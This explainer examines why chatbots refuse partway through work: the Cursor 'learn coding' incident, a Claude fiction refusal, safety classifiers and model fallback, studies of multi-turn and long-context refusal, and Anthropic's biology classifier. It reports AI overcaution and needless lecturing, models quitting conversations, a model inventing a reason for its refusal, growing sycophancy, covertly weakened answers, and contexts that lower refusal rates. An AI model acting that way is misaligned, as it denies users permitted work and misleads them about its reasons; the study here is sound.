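# Why chatbots that have been helping suddenly refuse, and how operators experience it

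## What an abrupt refusal is and which parts of a chatbot can cause it

A chatbot such as Claude or ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to continue a conversation. Developers train these models to decline some requests, and many add separate software that can also stop an answer. A refusal of the first message wastes little more than the time the user spent typing it. A refusal is more disruptive when the chatbot has already helped for an hour with a story or some code and then declines to go on, stops mid-answer or leaves the work to another model. People sometimes call this "mode-switching". Two incidents, one from 2025 and one from 2026, show how users experience it.

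In March 2025 a programmer was making a racing game in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. *Cursor told me I should learn coding* (janswist, 2025), a post on the company's forum, reported that after about an hour the assistant would not go past 750 to 800 lines of code. Inquirer's *Coding AI refuses to write code, tells user to learn programming* (2025) reproduced the assistant's message, which began "I cannot generate code for you, as that would be completing your work" and advised the user to develop the logic alone. Futurism noted that the assistant gave much the same reply when told to continue. Another Cursor user had files of more than 1,500 lines and had never seen anything like it.

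TechSpot likened the refusal to a philosophical objection but doubted that this was the real reason. It also repeated a guess that the model had picked up its tone from forums where programmers discourage hand-holding. A later reply in janswist's thread gives a different explanation. The reply apparently came from Cursor, since it refers to what "we" tell the AI. Going by the screenshot, the user had pressed "Quick Question", a function in which Cursor instructs the model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the time) to write no code and answer only in text. The user agreed and admitted to not having known which part of the editor was meant for generating code. This explanation is inferred from one screenshot, but if it is right, the refusal came from an instruction the user could not see and had little to do with the 800 lines.

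No such explanation is available for the refusal described in Android Authority's *I used to love Claude*, an opinion piece from July 2026. The writer was using Claude, the AI company Anthropic's chatbot, to sketch a short story in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on some religious claims. The model, Sonnet 5, refused, and kept refusing after the writer explained that this was fiction and that the aliens' evidence might turn out to be forged. When the writer entered the same prompts in a new conversation with the same model, it produced the scenario without objection. One retry is little evidence of how often this happens. When the writer later tried to provoke objections, only one of about half a dozen chats produced any real resistance.

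### Terms

A refusal is a response that declines the request, whether the model writes it or another part of the system imposes it. Refusals come in degrees. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts responses into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance. It classifies them by what they deliver, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then do the task anyway, or agree to the task and then don't do it. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) also counts it as a refusal when a model quietly steers the conversation away from what the user wants. It treats leaving the conversation as separate from refusing. When the researchers gave models the option to leave, some did so without having refused anything.

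A turn is one user message and the reply to it. The context is everything the model reads before it replies: instructions, earlier turns, files, search results and any stored memory.

*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, uses "operator" for a company or individual that accesses Claude through its programming interface, typically to build products and services. The person who types to the chatbot is the user. Someone can be both, such as a developer who uses their own app or a person who runs a private workflow on a model. Some operators run automated pipelines with no human user in the conversation. These often involve an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser, and a refusal can come halfway through a job that nobody is watching.

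Operators usually steer the model with written instructions that users may not see. Anthropic gives the example of an airline that tells its service chatbot not to discuss current weather. If a passenger gets several good answers about baggage and then asks about the storm outside, the refusal seems arbitrary to the passenger. But the operator intended it, probably so that nobody would take the chatbot's remarks as a forecast of delays.

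A refusal is abrupt when it follows a period of cooperation on the same work and comes without a warning that the user or the operator could act on. A notice that appears with the block does not count as a warning, because the work has already stopped. The Cursor refusal, as the user describes it, fits this definition. The Android Authority case is less certain, since the writer does not report how many turns went smoothly before Claude objected. It is still a clear example of a decision flip, because Claude refused the prompt in one run and answered the same prompt in another.

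Over-refusal means refusing a request that the developer's own policy would allow. Disappointing the user or the operator doesn't by itself make a refusal an over-refusal.

Several other failures feel similar to the person at the keyboard and have different remedies:

- In an outage the service fails whatever the user asks. A request for a pancake recipe returns the same error as a request for help with malware.
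- A usage limit depends on how much the user has sent. The product announces that the allowance has run out until four o'clock, and at four o'clock the same message goes through.
- A poor answer attempts the task and does it badly. In late 2023 ChatGPT went through a spell of oversimplified, thin responses, which, according to TechSpot, OpenAI described as unintentional and tried to fix.
- A refusal at the first message interrupts nothing. Someone who opens with a request for a tutorial on paralysing a person with a knife, one of the prompts that Li and colleagues used, has no finished work to lose when the model declines.

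The line between a refusal and a poor answer is the least clear of these. A model that leaves out half of what the user asked for may have misunderstood the request or held back on purpose, and readers can't always tell which from the text alone.

### Three possible causes

The model can decline in its own words. It generates the refusal the same way it generates any other reply, so the refusal appears in the chat as an ordinary message, often with a reason and an alternative suggestion. When Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, 77% of the outcomes were refusals of this kind. They chose the prompts to be harmful, so the figure doesn't show how often models refuse ordinary work. Of those refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason and 23% gave none. A stated reason can mislead anyone trying to find the cause. Cursor's assistant cited dependency and lost learning, but it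 had probably been instructed not to write code and made up a justification to fit. A model may decline at the thirtieth turn what it would have done at the third because of what has entered the context in between.

A safety classifier, a separate automated system that checks the conversation alongside the model, can block a request or cut off an answer. Anthropic describes the classifiers that guard against misuse in biology as smaller AI systems that detect a safeguarded task or a harmful output. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks run on every user request and cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results, so something the user never typed can trigger a block. The block can come before the answer starts or partway through, which explains some of the replies that break off in the middle. In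 the experiment by Li and colleagues, a safety filter stopped 2% of the requests, which returned an error from the programming interface. The researchers left these cases out of their analysis of wording because the model had written nothing. Engineers call it a false positive when a classifier flags content it was not meant to catch.

The system can also change the model. In a fallback, it re-runs a blocked request on another model, usually a less capable one. For Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable public models, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the new answer appears in the same conversation, with a notice and a label naming the model that wrote it. The substitute then handles the conversation until the user switches back. A safety router sends a message to a different model because of its topic, before any model has answered.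 Either way, the user may get a usable reply and notice only a change in tone or quality. Fortune (2026) reported in June that, besides these visible redirects, Fable 5 had limits that weakened its answers on some AI research without the user being told. Anthropic's later support page lists a narrow set of such AI development tasks among those that fall back visibly.

One episode can involve more than one of these causes. The Android Authority writer asked Fable 5 how the biology of an invented alien might work, for a story set around a real star. A safeguard on Fable 5 immediately switched the conversation to Opus 4.8, which partly refused as well, answering a much reduced version of the question to keep it "safe". A user who saw only the final answer could easily blame the wrong component. An operator who made that mistake would lose more time rewording the instructions to Opus 4.8, which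 would do nothing about the block on Fable 5.

Microsoft's early Bing Chat (2023) could end a conversation outright, either because an automated classifier was triggered or because its instructions were to stop responding in a confrontation with the user. Ensign and colleagues write that users complained it did this too often.

### What "mode-switching" means

A chat model generates each reply by processing the context again, and the context grows longer with every turn. To a user, these separate replies can look like the work of a continuous partner with a settled attitude. "Mode-switching" is a fair description of what people see when that attitude seems to change, but the visible change is not evidence that the model contains a helpful mode and a refusing mode with a switch between them.

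Fallback works because a model needs only the text of a conversation to write the next reply, so Opus can take over a conversation that Fable 5 began. Ensign and colleagues relied on the same property. They took real conversations between people and models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and had three other models respond to every user message. They left the earlier turns in place, including the replies, which none of the three models had written.

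Separate tests suggested that models were also more likely to leave when another model had written the previous reply, so the rates from the real conversations may be up to four times too high. Part of this effect may come from a stock GPT-4 sentence, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." Other models often chose to leave when it was in their context, and the researchers say they do not understand why. These findings are about leaving, so the numbers should not be applied to refusals, but they show that a few words already in the context can change what a model does next without any change to the model itself.

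A refusal can also be due to chance. Chat models normally pick their words with some randomness, so the same context can lead to an answer one time and a refusal the next. Chance alone may explain the refusal of the alien story, or the two conversations may have differed in some way the writer did not think of, such as stored memory. By the time the writer was pleading for the story, the contexts certainly differed, because only the first conversation contained a refusal and an argument about it.

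Something inside the network could still change sharply when the text passes some threshold. Finding out would require measuring the network's internal workings, which can't be done from a transcript.

### When a late refusal is right

An abrupt refusal can be the correct response, most clearly when the request has changed. Suppose someone asks over several turns how a sedative works, how long it lasts and how it interacts with alcohol, then mentions that the person who will be drinking it must not notice. The earlier answers were reasonable given what the chatbot had read by then, but answering the next question would not be. *Claude's Constitution* allows Claude to be more cautious when a user or an operator clearly has harmful intentions, even with related tasks it would otherwise assist with. An observer sees the chatbot answer three questions and refuse a fourth, which might look no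 worse than the others without the remark about the drinker.

Anthropic does not treat refusing as the safe default, however. The same document calls the risks of too much caution "just as real" as those of harm, and says that failing to help has downsides in most cases, though they are sometimes worth accepting. The company acknowledges that its models do not always behave as it intends. If the Android Authority account is complete, the alien story looks like an over-refusal.

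The Cursor case is harder to classify. Anthropic lets operators restrict what the model does in their products, so a model that writes no code in a question-only function is behaving correctly. But the model also lectured the user. In its constitution, published after the incident, Anthropic notes that someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to be taught how to write it. A short reply saying that this function only gives text answers would have followed the operator's instruction and sent the user to the right button.

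Anthropic says that it deliberately made the safeguards on Fable 5 broad, that they catch a large fraction of biology questions that could serve good or bad ends, and that it does not recommend the model for professional biology research. If a virologist doing legitimate research asks about a viral protein and is blocked, she has to finish the work on another model, but the block may be neither a false positive nor an over-refusal, because the classifier caught what its makers wanted it to catch.

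## When the model itself refuses late in a conversation

A model that has helped for twenty turns can refuse on the twenty-first because it decides whether to help each time it replies. If a chatbot has explained ten boxes of a tax form, those explanations are in its context when the user asks about the eleventh. They influence the answer as any other text in the context would, but they don't commit the model to finishing the form.

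### How a reply turns into a refusal

Developers teach models to refuse by training them on example replies, including refusals, and then rewarding the kinds of reply they want. Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, points out that companies also build their own policies into this reward, including rules meant to avoid legal liability or protect a brand. The form of the example refusals may also matter. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, trained on refusals that only give a reason with versions trained on refusals that give a reason and explicitly decline. The aim was to reduce false refusals.

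Training of this kind adjusts the numbers inside the model so that a refusal becomes a likely continuation of some contexts and an unlikely continuation of others. It doesn't give the model a list of banned requests to check. When a request falls somewhere in between, the surrounding words can determine whether the model refuses.

The model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the context for the next. A reply that starts "I'm sorry, but" will very probably decline, while one that starts "You'll need about" will very probably help. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, cites earlier research that found safety behaviour concentrated in these first tokens.

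*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal state of eight open models just before they write the first word of a reply, a point it calls the decision position. For each model, the researchers averaged this state over harmful requests and again over harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new request scores higher the further the model's state lies along that direction, toward the harmful average. When they drew one harmful and one harmless request at random from ordinary chat, the harmful one scored higher 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. This suggests that much of the information a refusal depends on is already present before the first word.

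But a model can detect that a request is harmful and still comply. Rodríguez and colleagues sent models the same harmful requests with and without a list of software tools in the context, asking for a prose answer each time. With the tools listed, refusal rates fell in all eight models, by 6 percentage points in one and by 39 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 94% to 55%. The models' internal states still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. When the researchers also told the models to use the tools, it took a higher reading on the harm measure to produce a refusal. An operator who adds a tool to a product may therefore change what the model refuses without changing its safety instructions.

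Earlier turns affect the decision in the same way, but how much depends on the request. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reports a test that placed a harmless exchange on a related subject before each plainly harmful request. An internal signal linked to refusal fired 93.0% of the time when the requests were sent alone and 89.5% after the harmless exchange, a very small difference.

Compliance changes more on borderline requests. Jordan tested nine commercial models on questions that asked for a negative opinion about a type of institution, such as which one deserved a particular criticism. After answering a neutral factual question about the same type of institution, all nine were less likely to comply, by an average of 17.8 percentage points. Claude Opus 5's compliance fell from 29% to 11%, and GPT-5 mini's from 46% to under 12%. Jordan had picked questions that Opus 5 refused at least some of the time,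 and counted partial answers as failures to comply, so these figures don't generalize to everyday requests. They still count against the assumption that a chatbot that has begun to help will be more inclined to continue. An earlier refusal also affects the next answer, making some models more likely to help and others less likely.

### A worked example: the sherry trifle

Suppose a volunteer is using a chatbot to plan a murder-mystery dinner for a village hall. In her first message, she explains that this is a play for forty guests, and that her friend Margaret will both cook the meal and act the part of the poisoner. The chatbot drafts a cast list, and by turn 5 it has suggested a menu that ends with sherry trifle.

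Over the next seven turns, the chatbot writes alibis, a will and a false clue about the gardener. At turn 13 the volunteer asks for the police surgeon's report, and the chatbot writes that the colonel died of arsenic in his dessert. It has little reason to refuse, since the report names a cause of death and teaches nobody anything. At turn 17 it writes a letter in which Margaret explains how much she hates the colonel. At turn 20 it writes a timetable for the evening, with the trifle at nine o'clock.

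Then the volunteer asks: "How much should Margaret put in the trifle for forty people?" She means sherry.

If this were the first message of a new conversation, it would look like a cooking question with a word missing, and the chatbot would probably ask what Margaret was adding, or guess. By turn 21, the context has Margaret putting both sherry and arsenic in a trifle, and much of the recent text is about the arsenic. If the model takes the question to be about sherry, the reply might open with "About a bottle" and go on as a recipe. If it takes the question to be about arsenic, the reply might open with "I can't help with" and go on to explain why it won't discuss doses of poison. The volunteer may get a different reply from one run to the next. If she gets the refusal, she will see the assistant decline a recipe question after writing a whole arsenic murder without complaint.

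The model was the same at turn 21 as at turn 20, and none of her messages was harmful. The number of turns also mattered little. The model could have refused at turn 14 if she had asked then, and twenty turns about invitations and parking would not have suggested poison.

In this example, a refusal becomes more likely if the product drops old messages to save space, as some do. The message explaining that this is a play is dropped first, and the remaining messages still contain a named woman with a grudge, a quantity of arsenic and a serving time.

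### Twenty turns in the laboratory

Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested a similar situation in *Beyond Over-Refusal*. They wrote 30 scenarios with 20 prompts each. Every prompt is acceptable within its scenario, though many would look dangerous without it. In one scenario, the user is debating controversial issues for an ethics or sociology course, and the chatbot supplies academic arguments without taking sides. In the first prompt, the user asks whether it is morally justifiable to kill one person to save five.

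On the first turn, the model received the scenario and the first prompt. On each later turn, it received the new prompt and up to four of its own most recent responses. The researchers classified the replies by hand as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal.

They ran four open models and reported compliance over the first 5, 10, 15 and 20 turns. DeepSeek-R1 did best, complying fully with 70% of the prompts in the first five turns and 56% over all twenty. Qwen2-VL did worst, falling from a little under 40% to 27%. These are running totals, so the twenty-turn figures include the early turns, when compliance was higher. For DeepSeek-R1, this implies full compliance with only about 51% of the prompts from turn 6 onwards.

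Yuan and colleagues attribute the decline to a build-up of small deviations. A response differs somewhat from the one a well-behaved model would give and becomes part of the context for the next, and the error grows until the model refuses. This explanation is plausible because an odd answer at turn 8 is as much a part of the context at turn 9 as anything the user wrote.

However, the design can't distinguish this explanation from a simpler one, which is that the model may be refusing at turn 15 because the text that made the prompt acceptable is no longer in its context. The model sees the scenario only at turn 1. Its answer to that first prompt, written with the scenario in view, is the oldest response in the context at turn 5 and drops out at turn 6. From then on, only the model's own later answers indicate that the conversation is set in an ethics seminar or a magical kingdom. If so,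 the refusal is a fair response to what is left. The same problem would arise with the volunteer's dinner if her first message disappeared.

Another comparison in the study is also evidence against drift being the full explanation. When Yuan and colleagues removed the context, full compliance generally fell. If the models' earlier answers had mainly been pushing them towards refusal, removing those answers should have raised compliance. In three of the four models, outright refusals stayed about level or fell slightly, so partial refusals must have replaced the lost full compliance. DeepSeek-Coder refused outright much more often, perhaps because many of the scenarios were technical and it was more likely to answer when the context made that clear.

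The prompts also differ from turn to turn, so if the later questions are harder, their effect would look like an effect of conversation length. The researchers tested four models, none of them closed like GPT or Claude, and the newest dates from January 2025, so the 56% shouldn't serve as an estimate for a commercial chatbot in late 2026.

### Harmful tasks over one turn and many

Rodríguez and colleagues found in one comparison that length made much less difference. They used harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public set of tests for agents, and measured how often each model refused in a single exchange. They then let the models work through the tasks over several turns and counted the runs that ended in a refusal.

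| Model | Refused, single turn | Refused, several turns | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 34.7% | 33.5% | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5% | 31.6% | +24.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.6% | 19.9% | +3.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 39.3% | 40.0% | +0.7 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 69.0% | 61.9% | −7.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.2% | 57.6% | −1.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 75.9% | 69.7% | −6.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.5% | 65.9% | +6.5 |

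The rates differ by 6.3 percentage points on average, rising for four models and falling for four. Much of that average comes from Llama-3.1-8B, as the other seven models' rates differ by less than 4 points on average. The models also tended to refuse the same tasks in both settings, with a correlation of 0.82.

The two tests differed in prompt wording and available tools, and the researchers call the comparison only indicative. It is also limited as evidence about late refusals, because an agent working on one harmful task gets no new requests from a user. The task's purpose is visible from the start, so a model that refuses is likely to do so early. For operators, the result means that more steps alone don't change the refusal rate much in most of these models, but it doesn't cover a person whose twenty-first question means something different because of the first twenty.

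In Lee's case study, a person asked new questions over 86 turns in a single session. The refusals varied with the subject of the question. The model analysed other companies and even fictional organisations, but repeatedly said it could not do the same for its own provider or that provider's policies. This is one user's conversation with one model, and Lee doesn't claim it generalises.

### Long use and agreement

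Models may also become less likely to refuse as a conversation goes on. In a study by researchers at Penn State and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 38 people used a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks. The researchers then tested how five models responded to requests for personal advice and to political topics, with and without the history of those conversations. According to Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report*, the history made four of the five models more agreeable.

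The kind of context seems to have mattered more than time or conversation length, although the headline suggests otherwise. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the announcement, found the largest increases in sycophancy when the model had a stored profile of the user, including a 45% rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such a profile can be much shorter than the conversations it comes from. Some models also became more agreeable when the added context was synthetic and had nothing to do with the user.

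A chatbot can also agree with a user and still refuse a request. For example, it might endorse his opinion of his brother-in-law but decline to write an anonymous letter about him. The study gives some reason to doubt that models become stricter as they learn more about a user, but it didn't count refusals.

### Very long contexts

An agent can fill its context much faster than a person can by typing, because the files it opens and the search results it fetches may all go in. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested four models on AgentHarm tasks while padding the context with up to 200,000 tokens of other text, about as much as a long novel. The padding included random tokens, fiction, encyclopaedia articles and descriptions of other tasks.

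With random padding after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, but its final figure is uncertain because the paper's abstract gives about 10% and its results section gives half the starting rate. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often at first, then more often as it approached the limit of how much text it can read.

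GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks dropped from 80% to 40% over the same range, so it was getting worse at the work in general, not becoming more careful as the context grew. It refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, even though its performance kept falling. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the refusals. A model that has lost track of its task might fall back on a refusal, though the experiment can't confirm this. The researchers reached the models through outside services whose filters may have stopped some requests, and they tested no Claude models.

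A small share of the refusals came after the agent had started work rather than at once. For example, an agent might run a search and then decline to post the result on social media. This share grew as the context got longer, especially for Grok 4 Fast. The tools in the experiment were simulated, but in a real workflow the agent may already have changed files or sent messages by the time it stops, and the operator has to find out what it did.

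*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found a clearer rise in refusals in a test with harmless material. The test includes questions that rest on a false assumption, such as why a shop closes on Mondays when it doesn't. The right reply corrects the mistake, but as the context grew, the models increasingly gave no answer. Claude Haiku did this in none of the cases at 2,000 tokens and in 89.6% at 128,000, and Sonnet 5 reached 78.8% by 512,000. The rate rose for every model tested, while their tendency to go along with the false assumption stayed flat. This is a narrow kind of question, and the refusals probably have little to do with safety, but the user still gets no answer.

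### Whether length raises refusal or lowers it

The evidence doesn't show that models generally refuse more, or less, as the context gets longer. In one study, every model refused questions with a false assumption more often as length increased. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that refusals weaken over the conversation when a user keeps pressing for something harmful. When the context was lengthened with padding, refusals rose in some models and fell in others. In the comparison by Rodríguez and colleagues, most models' refusal rates hardly changed.

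"Less stable" is the best short description, but it is easy to misread as "erratic." GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose between 10,000 and 200,000 tokens, and someone who had tested it at several lengths could have predicted the rise. At present, nobody can tell from short tests alone whether a model's refusal rate will rise or fall in long ones.

The effect of length is also hard to isolate, because a conversation's content usually changes as it gets longer. Padding a conversation with random tokens nearly isolates it, but customers don't write that way. In real use, content probably affects refusals more than length does, as in the example of the trifle. Long conversations about invoices should therefore worry an operator less than short ones about poisons.

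Short multi-turn refusal tests are still common. The one in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a recent open model, uses conversations that average three turns and contain at least one harmful turn each. A good score on it is useful, but it is weak evidence of how the model will behave on the twentieth turn of a harmless conversation.

### Models that can end the conversation

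After an ordinary refusal, the user can ask for something else. Some models can also close the conversation, and Ensign and colleagues measured how often models would leave when given the option. They tested three ways of leaving, in which the model could call a tool, write a phrase, or answer an inserted question about whether it wanted to leave. In continuations of real conversations, three open models left between 0.28% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and how the option was offered.

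The higher figures are too high, partly because other models wrote the earlier replies. In addition, about 22% of the exits after the inserted question were false. Correcting for both gives an estimate of 0.06% to 7% of conversations. The top of that range is still more than a hundred times the bottom, so the estimate is of little use for predicting how a particular product would behave.

Some reasons for leaving are predictable, such as abuse or harmful requests, but others arose in ordinary conversations. Qwen2.5-7B sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out a mistake. Its stated reason, which may not be reliable, was that it no longer trusted itself to provide accurate information. Users often correct chatbots, and a long working session is likely to include several corrections. The model also left some emotional conversations, including discussions of writer's block.

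A test of refusals may miss this behaviour. The researchers estimate that models left without a matching refusal in up to 13% of the continuations. On a separate set of single prompts, most of them harmful, the median rate of leaving was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open models. A model's refusal rate on those prompts didn't appear to predict its rate of leaving, although the statistical tests were inconclusive. The researchers did little work on long conversations outside the real transcripts, and they list extended, frustrated technical support among the situations that still need study.

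By July 2025, Anthropic had given Claude Opus 4 a tool that closes a conversation and prevents further messages in it. The company introduced it out of concern for the model's welfare, in case systems like Claude have interests that matter morally. Ensign and colleagues report that Anthropic's instructions allow Claude to use the tool only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the conversation, and never when someone may be at risk of suicide, self-harm or violence. If the user asks to end the chat, Claude must first check that they understand this is permanent.

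Claude must also warn the user explicitly before it closes a conversation. If it does, the ending is not an abrupt refusal in the sense used here, because the user has a chance to change course or copy any work they want to keep.

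## When a safety system stops the answer or changes the model

A safety classifier gives no warning before it blocks an answer, whereas Claude has to warn a user before closing a conversation. The classifier runs separately from the model, so the model's earlier replies may show no reluctance.

Anthropic and OpenAI both run classifiers on their most capable models, mainly to keep people from using the models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The two companies handle flagged requests differently, and both changed their methods during 2026.

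### One request through Anthropic's system

Suppose the treasurer of a small charity is writing its annual report with Claude Opus 5.5. She has connected the charity's shared folder so Claude can search it. After half an hour of work on the accounts and the chair's foreword, she asks Claude to add a paragraph about the trouble with the website in March. Claude searches the folder and opens a report by the contractor who repaired the site. Its appendix contains the script he wrote to show how the intruder got in.

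Anthropic's classifiers cover everything the model reads, so they check the script as well as her sentence. Anthropic says that people can still use Opus 5.5 to scan source code for vulnerabilities and triage security issues, but that its classifiers may flag requests to generate exploits (code that takes advantage of a security hole). They may or may not flag a working script for breaking into a website.

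If the classifiers do flag it, the next step depends on the model and the type of risk. Anthropic documented these rules in autumn 2026:

| What the classifiers flag | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology that could serve good or bad ends | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback; safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's |
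| Some work on building frontier language models | An Opus model answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning | Sources differ | Blocked | Blocked |

The last row covers attempts to extract a model's reasoning, which are blocked because competitors can use that reasoning to train their own models. For Fable, Anthropic lists these attempts among the requests that fall back to an Opus model, but *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for developers, recommends no fallback for them. An operator can trigger this block by accident, for example by instructing the model to write out all its reasoning before each answer.

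The treasurer's request falls under cybersecurity, so Opus 4.8 takes over. If the classifiers act before the answer starts, she sees a notice and then a paragraph from Opus 4.8. If they act partway through, two sentences from Opus 5.5 may already be on her screen. The developer guide describes what happens next in the API, the programming interface operators build their products on, when fallback is set up on Anthropic's side. If the product shows each answer as the model writes it, the second model continues from the existing text. If the product waits for the complete answer, the API leaves out the unfinished text and the second model starts over.

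The second model also has less information. The API passes it the conversation but drops Opus 5.5's private reasoning, which Opus 4.8 can't read. If Opus 5.5 worked out why two figures in the accounts disagreed but mentioned only the result, Opus 4.8 doesn't receive the reasoning behind it.

In the app, Opus 4.8 remains selected for the rest of the conversation, so it also handles unrelated requests, such as the treasurer's thank-you note to the volunteers. She can switch back to Opus 5.5 at any time, but the same safeguards may send her to Opus 4.8 again while the original request is part of the conversation. Anthropic says that editing the previous message before retrying often helps. That advice suits people whose own words caused the block, but the treasurer would have to realise that the contractor's report caused hers and ask for a paragraph that doesn't draw on it.

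Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, another guide for developers, is stricter. It tells them to remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or clear the whole history, because the refusals will otherwise continue. If an operator has set up fallback on Anthropic's side, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the model that took over, for about an hour. This avoids an attempt that would probably fail again.

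Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards. If they also block the request, the treasurer can edit her message and try again. For users who have turned off automatic switching, the chat pauses instead of changing models. A product built on the API switches models only if the operator has set that up.

### Why the block looks sudden

Judged only by what the treasurer typed, her request about the website was no riskier than the one before it. The contractor's report may have been in the folder for months, but it entered the context only when Claude opened it. The classifier checks much more text than the user's side of the conversation, which is the part she is watching.

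Retrying can add to the confusion. Anthropic warns developers that resending a refused request to the same model usually brings another refusal, unlike the model's own refusals, which can change between runs. If the treasurer starts a new conversation and Claude doesn't open the contractor's report, the paragraph should go through. The first block would then look random to her, although it had a definite cause.

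The same question may also get a different result after the company retrains a classifier, even if nothing in the conversation has changed. Anthropic says that it considers "account trust signals" to reduce false positives. Two people who send the same message may therefore get different results, and neither can see why.

Moving to a newer model can also have this effect. Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's because it is more capable in biology than Opus 5. An operator who upgrades from Opus 5 may find that toxicology questions that used to go through now trigger a fallback to Opus 5. The answers may be no worse than before the upgrade, but customers now see an interruption.

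### How a boundary produces false positives

A classifier of this kind typically scores each text by how closely it resembles what the developer wants to stop, and blocks any text that scores above a threshold. No threshold separates harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, because some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones.

Suppose 10,000 people ask questions about biology and ten of them want to make a weapon. With a narrow setting, the classifier might stop six of the ten, along with 50 harmless questions. With a broad setting, it might stop all ten and 1,500 harmless questions, so more than 99% of the questions it stopped would be harmless. A developer who thought that one missed request could lead to thousands of deaths might still choose the broad setting.

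Anthropic wants its biology classifier to block clearly harmful requests and dual-use requests, which could serve good or bad ends. As a safety margin, the classifier also blocks some similar requests that are very likely harmless. One argument for this margin is that people with bad intentions can disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research, and a classifier without a margin would be more likely to let it through.

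When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic set the classifier's boundary so broadly that it blocked almost all biology. Earlier classifiers had covered only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. Anthropic said it went further because it was worried about well-resourced groups using the models for highly risky research, and because the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models of Fable 5's class beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for this. The viruses in the test deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

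Good uses are also hard to tell from bad ones by the request alone. Anthropic points out that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. Someone asking how to do either might be a medical researcher or someone who wants to hurt people.

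Anthropic could instead have held Fable 5 back until the classifier was more precise, but it says this would have delayed general access by weeks or months. It judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that frustrating legitimate biologists was the lesser harm. This is reasonable if the model is as capable as the company says, though much of the evidence for that comes from its own tests. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in an early release. It had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing just over a week before, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

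Compared with a delay, the broad setting took little away from biologists, who would have been using an Opus model either way. But when their questions fell back to Opus 4.8, they missed out on Fable 5, the better model that everyone else had received. In blinded comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred molecular biology hypotheses from Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time. The company also says Mythos 5 sped up parts of its drug-design work about tenfold.

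### The August retraining

The classifier learns which content to allow and which to block from a set of written rules that Anthropic calls the classifier's constitution. This document is separate from *Claude's Constitution*. Over several weeks in the summer, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and asked internal and external experts for comments. It then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that the classifier still generally stopped harmful and dual-use research.

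Anthropic announced on 7 August that the new classifier had reduced biology fallbacks across its products by about 85% in its own testing. People asking about symptoms, lab results or biology lessons benefited most, and Fable 5 also became more useful to healthcare professionals for clinical work.

The improvement looks large partly because the original classifier was so broad. The figure also counts fallbacks of every kind, so it doesn't measure how many mistakes remain. A virologist's question about a viral protein still triggers the classifier, as Anthropic intends. By September the company listed biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, but a professional biologist could still find Fable 5 unusable for her research. The phrase "still generally" is the only public indication of how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses.

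By August, a fallback also meant a smaller drop in capability, because flagged biology requests went to Opus 5 instead of the less capable Opus 4.8 used at launch. Anthropic introduced the new classifier in its own apps and developer platform on 6 August, with Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry to follow. So for a time, an operator could have had a question blocked through one supplier and answered through another.

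A developer faces a similar trade-off when it trains caution into the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on biology prompts with no outside safeguards. Astra gave safe responses to 97.0% of the dual-use prompts, up from 91.1% for Sol. It also wrongly refused about 2.2% of the harmless prompts, up from 1.1%, which is a small increase on a test of this kind.

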